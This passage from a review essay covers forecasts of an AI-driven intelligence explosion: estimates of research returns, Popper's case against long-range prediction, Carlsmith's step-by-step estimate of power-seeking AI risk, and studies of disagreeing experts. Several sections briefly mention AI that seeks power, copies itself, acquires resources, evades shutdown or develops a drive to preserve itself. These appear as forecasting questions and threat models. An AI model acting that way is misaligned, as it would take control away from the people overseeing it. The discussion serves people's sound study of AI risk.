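If efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of effort, the returns are above 1 and k is positive. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Davidson concluded that the returns are probably above 1 and estimated them at between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026) collected other estimates and added his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

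| What improved | Published | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, by another team | 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI efficiency, from four sources combined | 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, the threshold between a slowdown and acceleration. But only the estimate for language models has a range that excludes a slowdown, so most of the evidence leaves open which will happen.

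Tadepalli's figure comes from dividing 0.92 by 0.86. The first number means that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the second that research staff grew about 2.4-fold. His sources give very different estimates of efficiency gains. One, based on the falling price of achieving a fixed score on a science test, implies more than a threefold gain each year, which would raise the returns to 1.36. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well in models of any size, implies a gain of about 9% a year, which would cut the returns to 0.1.

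He also objects that the simple model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. In his version, AI has to become both cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of research task. If it only becomes cheaper, research still has to wait for the tasks that only people can do, and if it only becomes more capable, the same computers are spread over more tasks.

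The capability condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli estimates those returns at 3.45, again with a wide range. But that figure assumes a particular split of research time between short and long tasks, under which each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. When he drew his inputs at random from the published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support such an estimate.

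Software is only one of the possible loops. AI could also design better chips, or build and run the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are its authors' judgements, and the odds are higher for the loops that involve more construction.

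*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback loops in which progress in one field helps research in others and a richer economy pays for more research. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Together, the loops can therefore produce explosive growth even if one of them would not do so alone.

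### What the measurements leave open

Researchers can count the staff at AI companies and track the price of a given level of performance and the length of the tasks that models complete. Better data would narrow the ranges in the table. But even an exact figure for the past would not give k for the future, because nobody has yet been able to observe whether the old ratio holds when AI does most of the research.

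The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may be limited, for example. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a robot factory that hired every engineer alive still wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Most growth models assume that this never matters. In his model, past returns below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but returns above 1 no longer guarantee one. Whether one occurs also depends on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing up research, which he says hardly anyone has studied.

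Ord also points out that each round of AI helping to build better AI takes time, and training a new model can take months. He proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, technology can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. It can still grow faster than any exponential. The equation with k leaves out this possibility because it treats improvement as continuous, so any acceleration makes technology infinite by a fixed date.

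Ord also argues that whether growth explodes depends on the whole future relationship between the level of technology and its rate of improvement, so a few years of measurements can't settle the question unless someone assumes the shape of the curve. He accepts that returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, but considers that evidence limited.

Whether growth is exponential depends on the units. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. METR's time horizon has a similar problem. It would become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, but that wouldn't make the model infinitely intelligent.

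Ord thinks technology could plausibly follow all the curves in turn. On this path, it grows exponentially while people do the research, then faster than exponentially as AI takes over and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper, and finally levels off. Kurzweil and Modis could then both be right about different stages.

The transformational view also doesn't depend on growth continuing to accelerate. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, the curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring as much progress in AI as a decade did at the old pace.

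## How much weight long-range forecasts and chains of argument deserve

A growth curve doesn't show in advance where it will bend, so anyone who forecasts AI's effects decades ahead has to rely on argument as well as data. People disagree about how far to trust such arguments. Some sceptics think nobody can say anything useful about technology that far ahead.

Fisher and Severini call this the question of time frames. They describe the study of very long-run history as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers haven't yet agreed on their methods. Researchers who plot all of history on one curve use concepts that most historians and economists don't. This is partly why arguments like the one between Kurzweil and Modis never seem to end.

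### Popper and the invention of the wheel

The best-known case against long-range prediction comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked *historicism*, by which he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns that let people predict its course. His main target was Marx. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's own summary of the argument:

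1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails in its basic aim.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper reasoned that if people knew today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he couldn't know how much farming would improve. A forecast can also make itself false by adding to what people know. Capitalists could read Marx, learn what might bring them down and change how they treated their workers. A convincing warning about AI might likewise prevent what it predicts, if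 governments acted on it.

Alasdair MacIntyre developed one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and an axle. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has already invented it, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept.

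He also argued that people can't predict choices they haven't yet made, that rivals deliberately mislead one another, and that accidents can change great events. He thought computers that could make decisions and compete as people do would face the same limits. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't fully predict the future either.

### From "not in detail" to "not at all"

Popper's third step claims more than his second supports. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions this example, but objects more directly that Popper defined future knowledge as knowledge people don't have yet, which makes it trivially true that nobody has it. This doesn't show how much new knowledge there will be or that it will make any particular forecast wrong, so people may still know some things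 about the future.

Popper conceded that his argument didn't rule out every social prediction, and he accepted economists' forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions. He rejected predictions of whole epochs, such as Marx's sequence from feudalism to communism. The prediction that "AI will lead to an age of abundance" is much closer to Marx's than to an economist's forecast for next year.

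Vernor Vinge went to the opposite extreme when he claimed to know that the singularity was coming but not how. He was right that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the route to it. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and it did so for decades, through manufacturing methods that nobody had invented when he wrote. AGI also isn't a radically new idea in MacIntyre's sense. He allowed that people could predict flying machines, because they already knew about birds and machines and only had to combine the two. Anyone who knows about people and computers can imagine a computer that does what people do.

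Being able to imagine an invention is no reason to expect it soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but seventy years later no fusion plant was supplying a power grid. In *Tempering predictions of progress*, Ballor concludes more modestly from MacIntyre that people can expect radical innovations without knowing what they will be. That supports a general expectation of surprises, but not Vinge's certainty about a particular one.

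Vinge needed a reason to think that *some* route would work. Moore had one, because his trend could continue even if any single method failed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, propose testing such trends with a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which the forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have appeared. Moore's law does well, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. Robin Hanson's series of growth modes does worse. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, for instance, the Industrial Revolution might have come much later, and Hanson's method would then give a different date for the next break.

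Popper's argument is strongest against claims about what would happen after superintelligence, because those events would depend on discoveries nobody has made. Vinge also thought people could not see past the singularity. Popper's argument also counts against confident forecasts of slow change, because anyone who predicts that societies will need decades to adapt to AI has to assume that neither people nor AI systems will find a much quicker way to adapt.

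### Boden's hundred-year forecast

Margaret Boden, one of Fisher and Severini's strong sceptics, went further than saying "nobody knows". In Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she said that AI could equal human intelligence in principle but probably wouldn't in practice, because the project was too difficult and too expensive. According to *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, an account of a lecture she gave in Cambridge, she told her audience that people who expected AGI within the next century would be disappointed, which is a forecast about a hundred years of technology.

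Her evidence was a set of things that AI couldn't do at the time, and that she thought it wouldn't be able to do for a very long time, perhaps ever. In one example, a young man can pick 30 pounds of blackberries in a day and a young woman can pick 20. A computer would add these to get 50 pounds for the two together, while an adult would smile and suggest rather less. Chatbots can now easily explain that joke.

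Boden believed that human-level AI would require a complete theory of human psychology. Developers trained large models on enormous amounts of text, and the models learned to handle jokes and context even though nobody had produced such a theory. Although Boden was a sceptic, her forecast failed in the way Popper described, because she assumed she knew what route AI would have to take.

The time frames in dispute have also changed since she spoke. Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead in his 2024 estimate of AI's effects, and he doubted that anyone could say much about longer periods. When transformational forecasts were about the 2040s, a ten-year limit excluded them. But in November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, well within that limit. The forecast that AI will take several decades to transform the economy now extends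 further into the future than the forecast of rapid transformation.

### Inside and outside views

A forecaster can start from the details of the case or from the record of similar cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called these the *inside view* and the *outside view*, and illustrated them with a mistake of his own. He was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision-making. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar groups had taken. The expert, who had just made an optimistic estimate himself, realised that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years.

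*AI 2027* mostly takes an inside view, because its forecast comes from a detailed story about how AI would speed up AI research. The comparison with electricity is an outside view. But the two kinds of view don't match perfectly with forecasts of fast and slow change. Hanson also takes an outside view, and it led him to expect an enormous break in growth. Narayanan and Kapoor also use an inside view to explain why each of their four stages takes time.

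Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some fields, but they complain that people who use it rarely justify grouping the cases they compare. Kahneman's expert knew of many teams that had written curriculums under similar conditions, but AGI forecasters have no comparable set of civilisations that have built it. An advantage of an inside view based on causes is that other people can examine each assumption separately, which is harder with a bare trend.

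A forecaster's apparent reliability is not much help in judging a forecast. In 1955 the founders of AI research proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most trustworthy forecast available at the time, but it was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field, was much closer to the truth about AI's early difficulties.

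### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters differ measurably in how far they trust theoretical arguments, and one reason for distrust is simple arithmetic. Suppose an argument for an AI catastrophe has six steps, all of which have to be true, and each has an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

An argument can be persuasive at every step and still probably be wrong. The probability that all its steps hold is very sensitive to the probability given to each one. In a six-step argument, 90% for each step gives 53% overall, and 70% gives 12%.

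The steps of a real argument are seldom independent. If AI turns out to be able to do all AI research, for example, it is also more likely to be able to run a company. The correct method is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second *given that the first is true*, and so on. In a six-step argument, if the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given those before it, the total is 62%. If we know only that each step has an 80% chance on its own, the total could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

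In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. The estimate overlooked that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the fifth should be higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He argues that people who break an event into many stages tend to forget to update the later probabilities on success in the earlier stages, and avoid giving any stage a probability near 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely.

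There may also be more than one route to an outcome. If three independent routes each have a 26% chance of leading to it, the chance that at least one does is about 60%. Routes usually share some steps, which lowers the figure. If all three share two of their six steps, it falls to about 51%. Sceptics who forecast that AI *won't* cause a sudden break are predicting that every route to one will fail.

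Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* assesses how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divides the argument into steps and gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands strategy | 65% |
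| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI safely than to build attractive versions that would seek power | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower almost all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Quite small changes can have this effect, since raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would have doubled the total. In a later essay he argued that people who expect to become more worried when they see more powerful AI should already be more worried, because a reasonable person shouldn't be able to predict which way their opinion will move.

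Carlsmith also asked reviewers to assign probabilities to the same steps. Daniel Kokotajlo arrived at an overall probability of 65%, and the philosopher David Thorstad at less than one in a million. Breaking the argument into steps didn't make them agree, but it let each see where the other disagreed.

### Whose claim is extraordinary?

Thorstad thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion have a great deal to prove. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, which turns the slogan into arithmetic:

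odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives the singularity a 1% chance needs evidence with a ratio of 99 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 20% needs a ratio of only 4. The same evidence can therefore satisfy one reasonable person and barely change another's estimate.

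Thorstad gives the hypothesis a low prior because of how much growth it requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, which would be very fast, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and then becomes infinite. Thorstad compares such projections to a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. The curve became infinite in 2026, but the population that year was a little over 8 billion.

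Thorstad adds that good ideas get harder to find and that past gains in hardware have been a poor guide to gains in intelligence. Hardware that doubles every two years improves about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but it is hard to say in what sense machines became 33 million times as intelligent. He then examines defences of the hypothesis by Bostrom and David Chalmers, and concludes that neither comes close to justifying the growth the hypothesis requires.

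This is a strong case against the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, which requires AI to become smarter than people by perhaps as much as people are smarter than mice. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, and says that weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent critics, defends the more modest hypothesis that technology will progress rapidly for a period once AI can contribute to AI research. A company with millions of artificial researchers might transform the world even if each were only about as capable as a good human one. Thorstad also wrote before METR found that AI had probably accelerated Anthropic's work, which supports the modest hypothesis but adds little support for infinite growth.

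Many transformationalists think the sceptics are the ones making an extraordinary claim, because greater intelligence has had enormous effects before. Humans have somewhat more brain than chimpanzees and much more culture, and those differences were enough for humans to build cities and develop vaccines and nuclear weapons. If AI comes to exceed people in the same abilities, transformationalists think it would be strange for its effects to resemble those of electric motors.

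Holden Karnofsky also argued in 2021 that ordinary growth is very unusual. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow or stop eventually, and people are living in an unusual period whatever happens next. That is correct, but it gives no reason to expect a break this century rather than a gradual slowdown over the next few thousand years.

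Both sides are choosing how to describe the event. The same events could fit the description "the fastest transformation in history", which sounds improbable, or "research will go faster when machines can do it", which sounds almost obvious. This choice is another form of the reference class problem, so a rule about who bears the burden of proof can't settle the matter. It is fairer to ask each side to state its prior and what has changed it.

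### Acting without a forecast

A government that declines to forecast the future of AI still has a policy. If it does nothing because nobody knows what will happen, companies will carry on under existing laws. That may be the right choice, but the government needs to justify it as it would any other policy.

People who agree that AI is hard to predict still disagree about how to govern it. According to Cosmos Institute, Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen think it is essentially impossible to predict AI's development even a few years ahead. They think rules written now would tie society to unreliable predictions and be hard to repeal, so they would rather let courts, standards bodies and individual states respond to harms as they appear. Hinton and Bengio also think companies can't predict what their systems will be able to do, but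 they conclude that governments should prepare to license the most advanced AI and to order pauses when a system looks dangerous.

The disagreement depends partly on which mistakes people could undo. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion whether or not it turns out to be needed, and prevents a $20 billion loss if the transformational view is right. The precaution is worth taking if that view has more than a 5% chance of being right, so even someone who thinks it is probably wrong should take it. Waiting for specific harms to appear before acting makes more sense when they are small and reversible, as many are, but it is a poor plan for a harm that would leave nobody able to respond. However, the same reasoning can justify precautions against a very unlikely disaster if someone imagines a large enough one, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of the disaster's probability as well as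 its size.

Some people therefore look for policies that make sense on both views. In a joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that AI companies should be more transparent, that outside audits are useful, and that governments need staff who can follow what the industry is doing. They also agreed that AI shouldn't yet control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. These measures would be a relatively small burden if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and they would give an early warning if it spreads faster.

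A slowdown is harder to justify in this way. A year's delay could be extremely valuable if an intelligence explosion is close, but otherwise it holds back medical treatments and gives slower-moving rivals time to catch up. A government considering a slowdown therefore has to judge how likely an explosion is in the near future.

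## What studies of disagreeing experts found

Experts give very different answers when asked how likely an intelligence explosion is, and researchers have studied these experts to try to explain why. Most of this work is about AI catastrophe rather than the speed of change, but the same disagreements about speed appear in it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Longterm Wiki. They estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes, and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

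The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also rated every other cause of extinction as more likely than superforecasters did, though the gap was widest for AI. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how vulnerable humanity is in general.

Critics suggested simpler explanations. They said that participants had lost interest over the months and that few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. Scott Alexander suspected that many people had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction.

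### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed a second study partly to test these criticisms. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together, show that they can state each other's views fairly, and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

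The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Its 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent. On these calls, both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

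The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

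After two months, every sceptic still gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but this had little to do with the sceptics. Six people lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants don't seem to have badly misunderstood each other. When they listed the best arguments on both sides at the end, each group's account of its opponents' case was close to what the opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that more engagement would have produced agreement. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, was firmer in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). He said there was no evidence that 1,000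 hours of engagement would have produced agreement. Some participants still complained that the other side had missed their point, and someone can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. But ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of a gap this large.

Experts in other fields also seldom give up their theories this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents. The participants in the AI studies mostly had each other's arguments to go on, so they had less reason to change their minds.

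### Measuring what would change a mind

The organisers and participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The *value of information* of a question is the amount of uncertainty a person expects its answer to remove:

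value of information = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

For a probability p, uncertainty is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

In the report's example, Alice gives an existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is 0.217 now, and would be 0.258 after the first answer and 0.189 after the second. Weighting those by 35% and 65% gives 0.213. The answer would therefore reduce her uncertainty by about 0.0045 on average, or 2% of the reduction from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The better questions in the study had similarly small effects.

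The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people's forecasts would be once they knew the answer to a particular question. Suppose that Alice now gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, to which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob 44%. In 2030 the data will show whether it did, and either way they will agree almost perfectly about extinction.

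### What 2030 could settle

The simplest form of the empirical explanation implies that many real pairs would resemble Alice and Bob, but few did. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. For the median pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the estimates of catastrophe were as follows.

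| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would find these abilities. Weighted accordingly, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that the study used, the question would close 5.35% of the disagreement. (The report also gives an expected gap of 21.48 points, which comes from applying that percentage to the original 22.7.)

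Blake and Yael would converge only if METR found nothing alarming, because Yael would then become slightly less worried. If METR did find the abilities, they would be further apart than before. Some sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median estimate among them would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought such a finding had only a 1% chance of happening.

The answers to several popular questions would not change the median person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group. These questions included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but said that such a success would not change their estimate of the risk.

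In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this needn't be true, so the failure to find such a question is evidence against the simple empirical explanation. But arithmetic explains part of the failure, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their forecasts much more than any single one.

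### Similar fears on different timescales

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that people would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force in events. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

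The sceptics had several reasons to expect such a long delay. They thought the last few percent of tasks might be important and very hard to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that robots might lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. These are mostly the arguments that Narayanan and Kapoor make about slow diffusion, so the study covered much of the dispute over speed even though its main question was about catastrophe.

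The dispute over speed is clearest in the forecasts of economic growth. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group.

Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the danger. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that AI that produced so much wealth would have to be controllable, others that it would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Both groups included people on each side. An economic boom could therefore settle the argument about growth without settling the one about catastrophe.

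The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population or making life miserable for most people.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly. Karger concluded that both groups are worried about AI and disagree mainly about when it will become dangerous. But the groups agree less than they appear to, because at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a higher 1,000-year figure than the median sceptic. Also, nobody has a record of forecasting accurately over 1,000 years.

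A disagreement about dates is empirical in principle, which favours the empirical explanation. If the concerned group is right, everyone may know by 2045, but evidence for the sceptics' view would build up only gradually, over uneventful decades before 2450.

### Two ways of reasoning

The participants also reasoned differently. A member of the concerned group, under the alias Teshi, explained that sceptics list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities and get a small number. Concerned people do the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and also get a fairly small number. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but each side treats a different outcome as the default.

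Both groups also agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. For sceptics, it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought it was more extraordinary to claim that people would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves, and some pointed to what humans had done to other species. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics saw the world as more resilient than the concerned participants did, and that the groups disagreed about how well humanity could coordinate.

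This is the study's best support for the philosophical explanation, and it closely resembles Fisher and Severini's account. Karger thinks there is significant evidence that worldviews and long-term expectations drive the disagreement, whereas the explanations based on poor engagement and short-term expectations failed. But the evidence about worldviews is less rigorous than the rest, because the researchers drew it from participants' comments and describe it as a set of observations rather than a detailed analysis.

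If the philosophical explanation is right, adversarial collaboration may have been a poor fit. Heterodox Academy, which publishes a guide to the method, warns that adversarial collaboration is probably less effective when the parties don't agree on what counts as valid evidence.

### Trust in one's own side

For each group, the most informative question that would have an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The table gives each question's value to the group's median member, as a percentage of the value of a perfect oracle.

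| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 0% | 2.43% |

Alignment researchers study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. If these researchers became much less worried, the median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all, because sceptics didn't trust the researchers' reasoning to begin with. Learning whether the researchers had become much less worried would, in expectation, increase disagreement in the median pair by about 10%.

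This could mean that people follow their friends, which would favour the social explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that surprising evidence had appeared. It is sensible to rely on other people's judgement in this way, as people do with doctors and mechanics, but how well it works depends on whom they trust. If each group trusts people who already reason as it does, the same news can persuade one group and not the other, even if everyone is honest.

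### How far to trust the result

The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, recommended many of the concerned participants. The study can therefore show how some thoughtful opponents differ, but not how common their views are among experts.

The central result also depends on people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, and those predictions were not very reliable. One question described two separate hypothetical incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of catastrophe given such incidents was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a later version, it was 17%, lower than their starting figure. The incidents had first seemed alarming but now seemed almost reassuring, perhaps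 because they might frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several later lowered them because policymakers had begun paying more attention. The two groups could therefore converge by much more than 5% by 2030, or not at all.

Readers objected to some of the definitions. One commenter on the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading. The commenter also asked whether AI would count as the main force in events if people deferred to AI advisers that truly served their interests, or slowly turned themselves into artificial minds. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post objected that one criterion in the METR question was much harder to meet than the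 others, because it would take a whole team of human engineers to do the same with a model built for specialised hardware.

The complaint about extinction is partly right. A strict definition of a bad outcome makes the sceptics look almost unconcerned, but the two groups still disagree under a looser one. For existential catastrophe, the concerned group's final median was more than 150 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. For the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, it was less than five times as high, but the gap was 27 points.

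The objection about the main force in events is more serious, because the medians of 2045 and 2450 may partly reflect different ideas of what "displaced" means. Some participants also didn't regard the change as bad.

### AI as a tool or an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He found that those who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think the risks were overstated and that anyone could just turn off a system that misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

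Field calls these two worldviews, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the dispute. But he counted correlations as low as 0.25 as links between beliefs, and we would also expect links that weak if many people had mixed opinions. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have believed both.

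He also suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. About 63% of the experts knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to protect themselves and gather resources. Only 15% of the experts who knew about *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

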